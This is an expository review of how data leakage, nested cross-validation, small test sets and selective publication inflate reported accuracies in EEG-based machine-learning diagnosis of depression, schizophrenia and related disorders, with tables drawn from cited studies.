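Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned what each patient's seizures look like, and that segments from the same seizure may have ended up in both the training and test sets. A segment-wise split can therefore inflate a score even when identity confounding is impossible. The larger drop for Alzheimer's disease fits with identity adding to the problem when each person has a single label, but the two experiments also used different networks and data.

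### What happens as the number of segments grows

If the leak comes from sharing people between the two sets, it should disappear when each person contributes only one segment. Lee, Cheon and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, checked this with 60-second recordings from 77 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 controls, either whole or cut into shorter segments. They tested two convolutional networks, the compact EEGNet and the 13-layer design that Acharya and colleagues used for depression. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

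| Segments per person | EEGNet, subject-wise | EEGNet, segment-wise | 13 layers, subject-wise | 13 layers, segment-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (60 seconds) | 74.8% | 74.3% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| 3 (20 seconds) | 79.8% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 72.0% |
| 4 (15 seconds) | 79.6% | 96.4% | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| 6 (10 seconds) | 79.9% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| 12 (5 seconds) | 78.7% | 98.1% | 74.2% | 79.6% |

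With one segment per person, the two splits are identical, so the small differences in the first row come from random variation. With only three segments per person, EEGNet scored 14 points higher with the segment-wise split. Cutting the recordings into more segments raised its segment-wise score to 98% but barely changed its score on new people. When Lee and colleagues let the segments overlap, the segment-wise score rose to 99.8% or more.

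The comparison is flawed because Lee and colleagues scored the two kinds of test differently. In the subject-wise tests, they counted a person as correct if more than 60% of that person's segments were classified correctly, while in the segment-wise tests they counted individual segments. This difference could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. For the last row, suppose that the classifier got all 12 segments right for every person who passed the 60% rule and seven right for every person who failed, the most the rule allows. The share of correct segments would then have been about 91%, still seven points below the segment-wise score.

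The deeper network gained much less from the leak, five to seven points in the rows with several segments. A network's depth is therefore a poor guide to how much a segment-wise split inflates its score. Lee and colleagues found that this network needed more training examples than EEGNet to do well, and it may also have been worse at learning to recognise people from so few segments.

### Three datasets, three kinds of model

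Racz and Csukly repeated the comparison for schizophrenia with three very different models. The first was a convolutional network originally trained on images. The second applied an ensemble of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to several hundred hand-designed EEG features. The third used REVE, one of a new class of models trained in advance on very large and varied collections of EEG, in some cases more than 10,000 hours. Racz and Csukly passed each segment through REVE and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

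Each cell gives the segment-wise accuracy followed by the subject-wise accuracy.

| Model | Moscow, 84 adolescents | Budapest, 77 adults | Warsaw, 28 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 85.3%, 81.3% | 80.5%, 67.7% | 86.3%, 58.1% |
| Decision trees | 95.4%, 82.3% | 94.4%, 64.9% | 97.5%, 64.7% |
| REVE with a linear classifier | 96.4%, 83.5% | 88.8%, 59.4% | 98.3%, 73.1% |

Pretraining did not prevent identity confounding. REVE's general description of a segment evidently preserves information about who the person is, and a simple classifier was enough to exploit it. Hand-designed features did not help either, and the decision trees lost more than the convolutional network in every dataset. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) reports the same pattern in 121 children. The accuracy of classical models with hand-designed features fell by more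 than 24 percentage points when no child appeared in both the training and test data, while a small convolutional network kept 72.7%. Researchers who avoid neural networks can run into identity confounding just as easily, although it is sometimes described as a danger of deep learning.

Averaged over the three models, the gap was widest for the Warsaw recordings and narrowest for the Moscow ones. Warsaw has the fewest people and the longest recordings, with 144 five-second segments each, compared with 20 in Budapest and 12 in Moscow. More segments from fewer people should make recognition easier, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings. The datasets also differ in participants' age, medication and equipment, so the number of segments may not fully explain the pattern.

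In the segment-wise column for the decision trees, the three datasets look almost equally easy, with scores between 94% and 98%. On new people the trees reached 82% for Moscow and about 65% for the other two. A segment-wise test thus hides differences between datasets as well as inflating the scores. (In a separate test, Racz and Csukly found that choosing features on the full dataset also raises accuracy, by about nine points.)

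### How many published studies have this problem

Brookshire and colleagues checked 63 papers that used deep learning to detect brain disorders from EEG for leakage, where data from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data in one set. Another 39 split the data by segment, three used both methods, and four were unclear.

Nine of the papers are about depression. Four of these split the data by segment, three split it by person, and two are unclear about the split. The four that split by segment include the networks of Acharya and colleagues, Ay and colleagues, and Mumtaz and Qayyum.

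For these counts, Brookshire and colleagues classed a paper as segment-wise if it described cutting the recordings into segments but didn't mention keeping each person's segments in the same set. Some teams may have split their data correctly without saying so, but a reader can't assume a precaution that a paper doesn't mention. The 39 also include seizure studies that trained a separate model for each patient, which can be a legitimate design. The search was not exhaustive, so the 27% of papers that passed is only a rough guide to the field.

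Racz and Csukly collected 95 papers on schizophrenia, which contained 119 analyses. They found at least one leak in 74 analyses and none in 25, and could not decide about the other 20. Their count includes leaks through feature selection as well as through the split. The median best reported accuracy was 97% for the leaky analyses and 86% for the clean ones. Only three of the 95 papers shared their code, so outsiders can rarely check what a team did.

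The 11-point difference between the medians is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because the two sets of studies also differ in their data and models. Six papers that tried both splits on the same recordings provide better evidence. Their average accuracy was 99.0% when the data were split by segment and 88.1% when split by person. According to Racz and Csukly, none of the six attributed the difference to leakage.

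### When the same person will be measured again

The case for subject-wise testing rests on the principle that a test should imitate the situation in which people will use the model, as Saeb and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. By the same principle, a test can include people from the training data if the model will be applied only to those people. Their survey of the literature left out "personal" models, which researchers train and test on each person separately.

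This defence doesn't work for the diagnostic studies. A segment-wise test measures how well a classifier can label people whose labels were in its training data. Those people already have a diagnosis, so nobody needs the classifier to diagnose them. The defence has some merit only where the label can change, as when a device tracks whether a known patient is getting better or worse.

Even for models of a single person, random segments are the wrong test. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* recommends holding out whole sessions or blocks of a recording instead. Ugail, Wirt and Howard's experiments on identifying people from their EEG support this. Accuracy was 98.7% within a session but between 75% and 82% across sessions, so segments from the same session have more in common than the person they come from.

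*CoupleFlow* (2026) measures the effect of data splits in another field, decoding which speaker a listener is attending to. Testing on pieces of trials that had also supplied training data inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. When the researchers held out whole trials but let them share stories with the training trials, the inflation was at most two points. The models exploited something about the individual trial. A split that separates only people or only trials protects against only one of the two kinds of leakage.

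Max Little made a different objection in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), a published exchange about the paper by Saeb and colleagues. He questioned the assumptions behind their argument and held that subject-wise testing leaves an important problem unfixed. One such problem is that splitting by person changes the measurement, but the classifier still learns from many segments of a few people, and recognising them still lowers its training loss. A poor score on new people may therefore reflect a model that used its capacity to recognise individuals, and the EEG may contain more information than the score suggests. Li and colleagues survey training methods meant to counter this, including some that penalise a network if a second network can identify the person from its internal features.

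Little's point is a good reason not to treat the 53% for Alzheimer's disease as conclusive evidence against EEG, but it doesn't support the 99.8% figure.

### The size of the gap varies

In one of the nine comparisons by Racz and Csukly, which used the convolutional network on the Moscow recordings, splitting by person lowered the score by only four points. The confidence interval runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of 0.7, so there may have been no effect. A defender of an older study could fairly say that splitting by person might barely change its score either.

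A classifier with a high segment-wise score might still detect a signal that would help with new patients, but the score alone is weak evidence that the signal exists or of how strong it is. In the experiments described here, segment-wise accuracies above 96% went with subject-wise accuracies anywhere between 48% and 83%, so no standard discount will correct the published figures. Brookshire and colleagues expect the bias to depend on how many people took part and how easily the model learns to recognise them. Finding out requires running the test again with all of each test subject's data held out of training, which takes little effort for public datasets such as the Malaysian one.

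### High scores on people the classifier has never seen

Some teams have tested depression classifiers only on people absent from the training data and still report very high accuracy. Identity confounding can't explain these results, since the classifiers can't have learned those people's labels during training.

*Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* (Ugail, Howard and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of such an experiment. The Malaysian collection it uses repeats identifiers, so "S1" is one person in the patients' folder and another in the controls' folder. A program that groups segments by identifier would merge the two into one participant with two diagnoses. After correcting this, Ugail and colleagues had 56 usable participants. They trained on about four fifths of them, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different divisions.

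An ensemble of decision trees that used the strength of the frequency bands at eight electrodes reached a balanced accuracy of 93.5% and an AUC of 0.986. Three convolutional networks on the raw signal reached 86% to 91%. The trees still scored 90.8% with only the five most useful features.

Other teams report similar figures. In *Simplifying Depression Diagnosis*, Vaniya, Habib and colleagues (2026) used a convolutional network on one electrode at a time and obtained 90% in a leave-one-subject-out test on a public dataset. That figure comes from three of the electrodes they tried, so it may be somewhat high. Elmir, Alaimia and Boubchir reached about 97% in a ten-fold subject-wise test with a network that treats the electrodes as connected points in a graph. ESTIN's *Advancing Reliable AI in Mental Health*, which reports that result, is a news page promoting the institution's own researcher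 and gives few details.

These results rule out the most pessimistic reading of the split experiments, that the classifiers detected only identity. In the Malaysian collection, at least, patients and controls differ in a way that carries over to other members of the same collection. The results don't establish what that difference is. The trees of Ugail, Howard and colleagues relied most on the relative strength of beta waves. Beta activity may be higher in depression, as the team suggests, but sedatives also raise it. The patients were recorded before starting SSRIs, but the public data contain too little information about medication to exclude other drugs. A subject-wise split doesn't rule out a drug effect, because a new patient from the same hospital may well be taking the same drugs as the patients in the training set.

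Accuracy was much lower in a larger and more varied sample. *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response* (2026) pooled recordings of 203 depressed patients and 146 controls from several collections, including ones from Prague, Leipzig and Canada. Its network classified 67.5% of unseen people correctly, compared with the 58% that would have been correct if everyone were labelled depressed. Sensitivity was 68.4% and specificity 66.7%.

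Pooling makes it harder for a network to exploit the peculiarities of one hospital, which could explain why the score is so far below 93.5%. But it also adds differences in equipment and patients that could hide a real signal, and the models were different. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the higher figures are specific to one collection, though it makes that a serious possibility. Splitting the same 56 or 63 people differently cannot settle the question.

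## Leakage through the choice of features and models

A subject-wise split keeps a test person's recordings out of the training set, but test data can still influence other choices researchers make. These include which features to keep, which settings to use, when to stop training, and which of several complete methods to report. If the test people's diagnoses affect any of these choices, the classifier's score on those people will on average be too high.

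### Choosing features on all the data

A researcher can compute thousands of features from one EEG recording, such as the strength of each frequency band at each electrode, the link between each pair of electrodes, and the average and spread of these over time. With a few dozen participants, some features will differ between patients and controls by luck. Suppose the researcher ranks the features by how well they separate the groups in the whole sample, keeps the top ten, and only then cross-validates a classifier. The ranking has already used the diagnosis of every person who will later serve as a test case. A feature that reached the top ten by luck did so partly because the test people's values happened to match their diagnoses, so it will seem to work on them but would not help diagnose a new patient.

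Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, measured how much this leakage inflates accuracy. They had noticed the problem in a published study that used 6,424 EEG features to predict which depressed patients would respond to the antidepressant escitalopram. Following that study's procedure, they drew a random 80% of the sample 100 times and gave a feature one vote each time it differed significantly between the groups. Features with enough votes went to the classifier. They ran this selection once on all participants, then separately within each round of cross-validation, using only the training participants.

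Shim and colleagues' real data were resting EEG recordings from 58 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 controls, with 5,940 measures per person of how steadily the signals at two electrodes stay in step. Each person supplied a single row of numbers, so identity confounding was impossible. A support vector machine, which separates two groups with the widest margin it can, reached 77.1% accuracy when feature selection used everyone's data and 68.0% when it used only the training participants' data. The gap was wider on simulated data. At the most lenient vote threshold, the accuracies were 83% and 50%, so a classifier that was only guessing appeared to be good. Shim and colleagues concluded that selecting features from everyone's data can inflate a result, not that the escitalopram result was false.

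Racz and Csukly repeated the test on their three schizophrenia datasets. They averaged each person's segments into one row of about 400 features, kept the best ten, and held out every possible pair of one patient and one control in turn.

| Data | Features chosen on everybody | Features chosen on training data only |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated (Shim and colleagues) | 80.5% | 59.1% |
| Post-traumatic stress, 116 people (Shim and colleagues) | 77.1% | 68.0% |
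| Schizophrenia, Moscow | 90.9% | 80.8% |
| Schizophrenia, Budapest | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| Schizophrenia, Warsaw | 63.8% | 56.4% |

The average inflation in the schizophrenia data was 8.72 percentage points. In another pipeline, where Racz and Csukly kept the better half of the features and used decision trees, the same mistake had a negligible effect. This is probably because chance affects which ten features are selected much more than which 200 of 400 are. The two pipelines also differ in classifier and in the number of rows per person, so this explanation is unproven. *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, also reports a small effect in one case, where selecting features on the full dataset raised the result from 0.737 to 0.773.

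The mistake is common. Racz and Csukly found it in 34 of the 95 schizophrenia papers they reviewed. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 papers that classify emotions from one public EEG dataset. Of the 37 that reduced the number of features, 27 appeared to have done so using all the data, two did it correctly and eight were unclear. A review of epilepsy studies, *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, found the mistake in every study that selected features.

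This kind of leakage is also easy to commit without noticing. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a brain-imaging study, describes a typical case. A researcher identifies the brain networks that differ most between two groups, then uses them to predict each person's group. Both steps are standard practice, but doing both on the same people is leakage.

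### Choosing settings and a stopping point

Most classifiers have settings that the researcher must choose, such as how heavily to penalise errors on the training data. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed that using the same cross-validation to choose the settings and produce the published score can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. They generated datasets of 40 cases, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random numbers per case and no real difference between the classes. In each round of leave-one-out testing, they picked the three best features using only the other 39 cases, so the choice of features did not leak information about the held-out case. They then tried a grid of values for two settings of a support vector machine and kept the pair with the lowest error. Any such classifier has a true error of 50%,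 but the lowest cross-validated error averaged 41.7%, and in a quarter of the datasets it was more than 20 points too low.

The measured error of each setting is its true error plus some luck, so the setting with the lowest measured error tends to be one that had good luck. Suppose that *k* settings have the same true error, and that each estimate is independently and equally likely to fall above or below it. The chance that the lowest estimate falls below the true error is then 1 − (1/2)^*k*, which is 50% for one setting, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten.

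Khan and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with a watermelon. They fitted an EEG cap to it, recorded for over an hour, extracted 40 one-minute trials and labelled them at random. Tuning the classifier using the test trials raised its accuracy from 50.5% to 77.6%. In a separate experiment, selecting features on all the trials added 17 points.

Researchers usually stop training a neural network when its loss on the validation set stops falling, then restore the weights from the pass through the data with the lowest loss. Many leave-one-subject-out studies have no separate validation set, so they use the held-out person's data, which all carries the same diagnosis, both to choose the stopping point and to test the network. A network that has learned nothing useful may still output "patient" more often after some passes and "control" more often after others. Choosing the pass with the lowest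 loss then favors one where the network tends to output the held-out person's own diagnosis. Such a network could score far above 50% without being able to diagnose anyone.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation prevents both kinds of leak by putting every choice inside a second loop. With 48 people it could work like this:

1. Set one person aside.
2. Divide the other 47 into ten groups. For every candidate combination of features and settings, select the features and train on nine groups, then measure performance on the tenth. Repeat until each group has been the tenth.
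3. Take the combination with the best average score and repeat the selection and training on all 47 people.
4. Apply the resulting classifier once to the person set aside, and record its output.
5. Start again with the next person, until all 48 have been set aside once.

The winning combination's scores in the second step are too high, but this does no harm because they are used only to choose it. The published score comes from the fourth step, where the test person's diagnosis has played no part in any decision. Varma and Simon found this estimate to be almost unbiased. When they gave ten of the 6,000 features a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate of the error averaged 35.3%, slightly above the true error of 32.0%.

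A nested score applies to a procedure for building classifiers. Each round can end with different features and settings, so the score may not belong to any single marker. Many researchers would rather publish one marker, which may be partly why they choose it first and test it afterwards. The simulations in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* indicate that, when researchers nest only part of the work, nesting the choice of features matters more than nesting the choice of settings.

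In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest comparison of nested and ordinary subject-wise tests. They trained more than 100,000 networks of four designs. One task was to tell 40 people with Parkinson's disease from 41 controls, and another was to separate Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy ageing in 88 people. In the ordinary leave-one-subject-out test, they used the held-out person's data both to decide when to stop training and to test the network. In the nested test, they used a different person's data to decide when to stop, and repeated the training with every possible choice of this second person.

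The table gives the share of segments classified correctly for the median person. The nested figures are calculated from the relative changes that Del Pup and colleagues report. The networks are listed from simplest to largest.

| Network | Parkinson's, ordinary | Parkinson's, nested | Dementia, ordinary | Dementia, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99% | 88% | 88% | 63% |
| EEGNet | 98% | 77% | 94% | 60% |
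| DeepConvNet | 100% | 82% | 91% | 52% |
| T-ResNet | 91% | 70% | 74% | 45% |

The drop is as large as 39 points even though all these tests were subject-wise. The medians make the networks look better than they are, because a median can be 100% even when nearly all segments are misclassified for a large minority of people. The nested test also changed the ranking in the dementia task, where ShallowConvNet moved from third in the ordinary test to first. Researchers who rely on the ordinary test will tend to choose larger networks than their data justify.

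Holding out a tenth of the people at a time, instead of one person, gave a smaller effect in the same direction. On a third task, in which every participant moved or imagined moving each fist, the ordinary and nested results were much closer. Stopping training at a point that happens to suit the test data helps less when one person's segments have several different labels.

Del Pup and colleagues applied no significance tests, because the many networks share most of their training data. They also point out that the comparison alone can't show whether one method overestimates performance or the other underestimates it. The nested networks trained on one person fewer, but that could hardly explain a gap of 20 or 30 points. A preliminary check with a further level of nesting indicated that the ordinary tests were too optimistic. Even the nested tests were not completely free of leakage, because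 the team had chosen the learning rates, which set the size of each weight change, using validation scores on the same datasets.

The main argument against nesting is the amount of computation it requires. For up to 20 people, Del Pup and colleagues recommend leaving one person out in both loops, which takes at most 380 training runs. For up to 50, they recommend leaving one person out in the outer loop and using ten groups in the inner one. For larger samples, they recommend ten groups in both loops, which takes 100 runs. These numbers are manageable for the small networks common in EEG research.

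Choosing a model by its score on a set of trials biases that score, but the choice may still be a good one. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, saved a network after each of 80 training passes and picked the version that did best on one set of trials. Choosing among 80 versions instead of five raised the score on those trials by 6.24 points, while the score on other trials from the same session changed by −1.24 points, which is compatible with no change. But when the training data came from a different session, the score on the other trials rose by between 2.75 and 4.47 points, roughly a third to a half of the apparent gain. In that case, the larger search had found a better network, and the rest of the apparent gain was due to chance. The researchers could separate the two only by testing on trials they had not used to choose the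 network.

### Reporting the best of many pipelines

Nesting prevents leakage only from choices made inside the loops. A researcher may run a nested test correctly, find the result disappointing, change the filter or the type of classifier, and run the test again. If the researcher publishes the best run, they have used the outer test data to choose the pipeline.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this effect on gene activity in 62 colon samples and 102 prostate samples, some cancerous and some normal. They combined ten common classification methods with various settings and ways of selecting genes, which gave 124 variants. They then shuffled the labels to remove any real link with gene activity, and cross-validated all 124 variants on 20 shuffled versions of each dataset. The typical variant had an error of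 43% on the colon data and 52% on the prostate data, while the best of the 124 had a median error of 31% and 41%. The best variant's error on the colon data was even lower than the 35% that would come from always answering "tumour", since most of those samples are tumours. Choosing among methods contributed more to the bias than choosing settings within a method.

In principle, a researcher could list all the pipelines in advance and let the inner loop choose among them. Boulesteix and Strobl thought this would take a great deal of computation and be hard to interpret, and they wanted more research before recommending it. Such a list also can't include ideas a researcher has after seeing the results, or account for choices made by other teams using the same public recordings. Even in the Korean study of unmedicated patients, which used nested cross-validation, the researchers chose the classifier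 family by its outer-loop scores.

Boulesteix and Strobl proposed two remedies. For datasets of 150 cases or more, they suggested setting part of the data aside until researchers have settled on one classifier. For smaller datasets, they suggested repeating the entire search on shuffled labels and reporting the lowest error on the real labels next to the typical lowest error on the shuffled ones. For the colon data, that would mean reporting an error of 11% against a baseline of 31%, which is still impressive, but less so than 11% against 50%.

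### A three-part marker from 48 people

Zhang, Kan and colleagues tried to avoid leakage in *Interpretable machine-learning for depression classification based on a three-component EEG marker* (2026), and explained why random segment splits are wrong. They recorded resting EEG at eight electrodes from patients at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, and from healthy controls. They computed 2,494 features for each of the 23 patients and 25 controls who remained after quality checks.

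They then compared the two groups on every feature, using all 48 people. They considered the size and statistical significance of each difference, the feature's AUC on its own, whether the direction of the difference stayed consistent when they resampled the participants, and whether the difference fit what is known about depression. They used these criteria to define a marker with three parts. Two describe how unevenly the front and back of the head are linked across electrode pairs, one in the beta band and one in the gamma band. The third describes how much the left-right balance of beta waves at two frontal electrodes varies over time. The gamma measure was the strongest of all 2,494 features.

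The leave-one-subject-out test began only after this. A support vector machine with the three features reached an AUC of 0.910 and classified 41 of the 48 people correctly. Two convolutional networks trained on the raw signal scored 0.456 and 0.433 under what Zhang and colleagues describe as the same protocol.

All three classifiers were tested on people left out of the training, but the protocol otherwise differed. For each network, the team specified three configurations beforehand and chose among them in every round using an inner split of the training people. The marker, however, had been chosen using all 48 diagnoses. For the support vector machine and the three other classifier families they tried, the team reported the configuration with the highest leave-one-subject-out AUC, so the test results influenced the settings as well. They published the results of all four families, which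 ranged from 0.826 to 0.910. The networks scored about as expected from guessing, but they didn't benefit from leakage, so their failure doesn't show that a compact marker works better than a network.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they established the marker and the classifier configurations on the same cohort, so the result is an internal validation. In the abstract, they call the study a pilot and ask for independent cohorts, but they mention "strict subject-wise" validation and give the AUC of 0.910 without this qualification.

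How high an AUC could luck alone produce here? The paper contains no such estimate, so the following is an independent, rough calculation. If a feature has nothing to do with depression, its AUC in a sample of *n*₁ patients and *n*₀ controls varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12 *n*₁*n*₀)].

For groups of 23 and 25 people, this standard deviation is √(49/6,900), or about 0.084, so a single useless feature would rarely have an AUC above 0.67. But the best of 2,494 independent useless features would on average be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, at an AUC of 0.79. Zhang and colleagues counted differences in either direction, which raises the expected maximum to about 0.81.

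The real features are far from independent, which lowers the figure. Many are the mean, median and spread of the same quantity, or the same measure at neighbouring electrodes. If they behaved like 100 independent features, the best would reach about 0.73 by luck. But the marker combines three features, and three useless features that each reached 0.75 by luck would together give about 0.88 if they were normally distributed and uncorrelated within each group. The two linkage measures are probably correlated, so combining them may help less than this. An AUC of 0.910 is above most of these figures, but much closer to them than to 0.5.

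Zhang and colleagues tested their result against chance, but their test cannot detect this leak. They kept the classifier's 48 output scores fixed, shuffled the diagnoses among the people 10,000 times, and recalculated the AUC each time. The shuffled AUCs centred near 0.5, and the real one lay far outside them (p < 0.001). This shows that the scores are associated with the diagnoses in this sample. But the team had chosen the features because they were associated with those diagnoses, so we would expect some association even if all 2,494 features were useless. The team did not repeat the feature selection for each set of shuffled diagnoses, so the shuffled AUCs were not inflated in the same way.

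A fair version would repeat everything for each shuffle, including the search for a marker, the choice of configuration and the leave-one-subject-out test. *Predicting Classifier Performance with Limited Training Data* describes a partial version, which retrains the classifier on shuffled labels. No program can exactly repeat the selection of the marker, because it involved judgement. Zhang and colleagues passed over some strong alpha features and kept a weaker beta one because it fitted the mechanism they had in mind. If they settled on that mechanism before seeing the data, the marker is less likely to be purely the result of luck.

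The difference between the groups may still be real but smaller than 0.910 suggests, or real but due to medication, about which the team had no information. A test on new people, with the three features, the classifier's weights and the threshold all fixed beforehand, would settle whether the marker separates patients from controls. The new sample would not have to be large to distinguish an AUC near 0.9 from guessing. With another 23 patients and 25 controls, such a result would be more than four standard deviations above guessing, and the search through 2,494 features could not explain it.

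## What a small test set can and cannot show

Even if a team avoids every leak, fixes its classifier in advance and tests it once on new people, the score still depends on who happened to take part, and luck matters more with fewer people. Most tests in this field are small. *Machine learning approaches for diagnosing depression using EEG*, a review, covers 36 studies published since 2010, only three of which had more than 100 cases.

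### People are the independent observations

At their shortest segment length, Lee and colleagues had 1,620 segments, 12 from each of 135 people. If a classifier is wrong about one of a person's segments, it will probably be wrong about the others too, so its answers on those add little information. A score based on 1,620 answers is therefore less precise than it looks.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of segments per person and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's correctness on any two segments from the same person. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If *m* results each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*m* when they are independent, but (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] when every pair has correlation ρ. Dividing the total number of segments by the design effect gives the effective sample size,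 the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

If ρ is 0.9, the design effect for 12 segments is 1 + 11 × 0.9 = 10.9, and the 1,620 segments carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. An accuracy of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points if all 1,620 segments were independent. The 0.9 is an assumption, but even with ρ at 0.5, the effective sample size would be only 249.

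Cutting the recordings into more segments hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of people divided by ρ, which is 150 here. Lee and colleagues had 4,860 segments when they let them overlap, but with the same ρ the effective sample size would still be only about 150. Counting people instead of segments avoids this problem.

### Confidence intervals for a count of people

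With one answer per person, a test resembles a series of coin tosses in which the classifier is right with an unknown probability *p*, its true accuracy. The share of correct answers among *n* people varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. A 95% confidence interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations. (This version is called the Wilson interval.)

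If a classifier gets 11 of 15 answers right, it scores 73%, and the interval for its true accuracy runs from 48% to 89%. If the true accuracy were 48%, the standard deviation of the score would be 12.9 points, which puts 73% at the upper edge of what luck usually produces. If the true accuracy were 89%, 73% would be at the lower edge.

| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
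|---|---|---|
| 11 of 15 | 73% | 48% to 89% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 58 of 64 | 91% | 81% to 96% |
| 66 of 92 | 72% | 62% to 80% |
| 580 of 640 | 91% | 88% to 93% |

The first row is Akbari and colleagues' result from their strictest test on 15 patients. It is compatible with both guessing and a useful predictor. The fourth row matches the Korean study of unmedicated patients. Its accuracy is no higher than the first row's, but its interval lies entirely above the 54% that the team would have reached by calling every patient's depression stable.

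A classifier that is right about 58 of 64 people is clearly better than guessing, but its true error rate could be anything from 4% to 19%. A test on 64 people also cannot show which of two good methods is better. Suppose a second classifier gets the same 58 people right and three more. If two equally good classifiers disagreed about three people, the same one would be right about all three a quarter of the time. Many improvements reported on small public datasets are this small.

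These intervals describe only the luck of who took part. They do not correct a score that a leak has inflated.

### Cross-validated scores are less certain still

The coin-toss model is a best case. Cross-validation trains several classifiers on overlapping groups of people, so the results of the rounds are not independent, and a different sample would also produce different classifiers. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured the effect by simulating two groups that a linear classifier could separate with 75% accuracy. He cross-validated the classifier on samples of various sizes and compared each score with the same classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He combined the results with experiments on real brain scans to estimate rough error bounds, with about 5% of scores falling outside them in each direction.

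| Sample size | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the cross-validated accuracy, in points | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |

For 100 cases, the coin-toss model gives a margin of error of only ±7 points. A public contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans had errors of a similar size. It scored each entry once on 30 people and once on 28 others, and the two scores commonly differed by up to about 15 points.

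Researchers often judge the precision of a cross-validated score by how much it varies from round to round. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bounds calculated this way were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Repeating the split has a similar limitation. Ugail, Howard and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 93.5%, with a 95% interval of 89.6% to 96.8% based on ten splits of the same 56 people. That interval shows how much the average depends on the split, and another hundred splits would narrow it without adding participants. The uncertainty about new people is larger, since even a simple count of 52 correct out of 56 has a 95% interval of 83% to 97%.

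A small sample also makes it more likely that a researcher who tries many pipelines will find one that scores well by chance. Varoquaux ran almost 50 pipelines on brain scans whose labels he had altered so that no pipeline should beat 50%. With 12 scanning sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%, but with four sessions the best reached 71%. In *Reproducibility of electroencephalography biomarkers for diagnosis of major depressive disorder*, pipelines applied to 32 people averaged 49.3%, but individual scores ranged from 18.9% to 87.2%.

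### One depression classifier, many small tests

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) starts from a contest in which 49 teams tried to identify depression from structural brain scans of 2,240 people. The teams were 60% to 65% accurate on a large independent test set, although many smaller studies had reported accuracies of 80% or more.

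Flint and colleagues took a balanced sample of 934 patients and 934 controls from these data. A linear support vector machine reached 61% accuracy on this sample. To study the effect of the test set alone, they trained one of these classifiers on 1,254 people and left it unchanged. They then tested it on random samples from 300 other people, drawing 1,000 samples of each size up to 150.

| People in the test set | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Chance of 70% or more |
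|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 95% | 30% |
| 100 | 51% | 79% | 13% |

The classifier was the same every time, so a team that happened to draw the most favorable sample of 20 people could have reported 95% for a method whose true accuracy was about 61%. With a test set of 100, a true accuracy of exactly 61% would produce a score of 70% or more only about 4% of the time. The 300 people were probably, by chance, somewhat easier to classify than average. The pattern was much the same with 48 other pipelines and with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans. It therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to brain scans and applies equally to EEG, although the 61% figure is not evidence of how well EEG works.

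Flint and colleagues also did the reverse, training on small samples and testing on 300 people. Classifiers trained on 20 people scored between 32% and 69%, so none scored very high. Average performance stopped improving beyond about 30 training participants. These were linear classifiers, which learn a simple rule, and the team expected more complex models to need more data. For this problem, at least, the misleadingly high scores came mainly from small test sets.

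### How selective publication raises the average

Chance raises some scores and lowers others, so noise alone would leave the average published accuracy about right. The average rises when researchers or journals prefer high scores. Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on 100 different random splits of 45 EEG trials, in which one person imagined moving a hand or a foot. Accuracy averaged 62% but ranged from 33% to 88%. As Kinahan and colleagues point out, if 100 laboratories had each tried one split, those with high scores would have been the most likely to publish.

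Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 61% and teams publish only results of 70% or more. About 28% of tests on 20 people would reach 70%, with an average accuracy of 74%. About 4% of tests on 100 people would reach it, with an average of 71%. A test on 1,000 people would almost never reach it, but a team that had recruited that many people would probably publish anyway, and would report about 61%. Published accuracy would then fall from 74% to 61% as samples grew, even though the classifier was equally good throughout. Normally one would expect more training data to raise accuracy, or at least not lower it.

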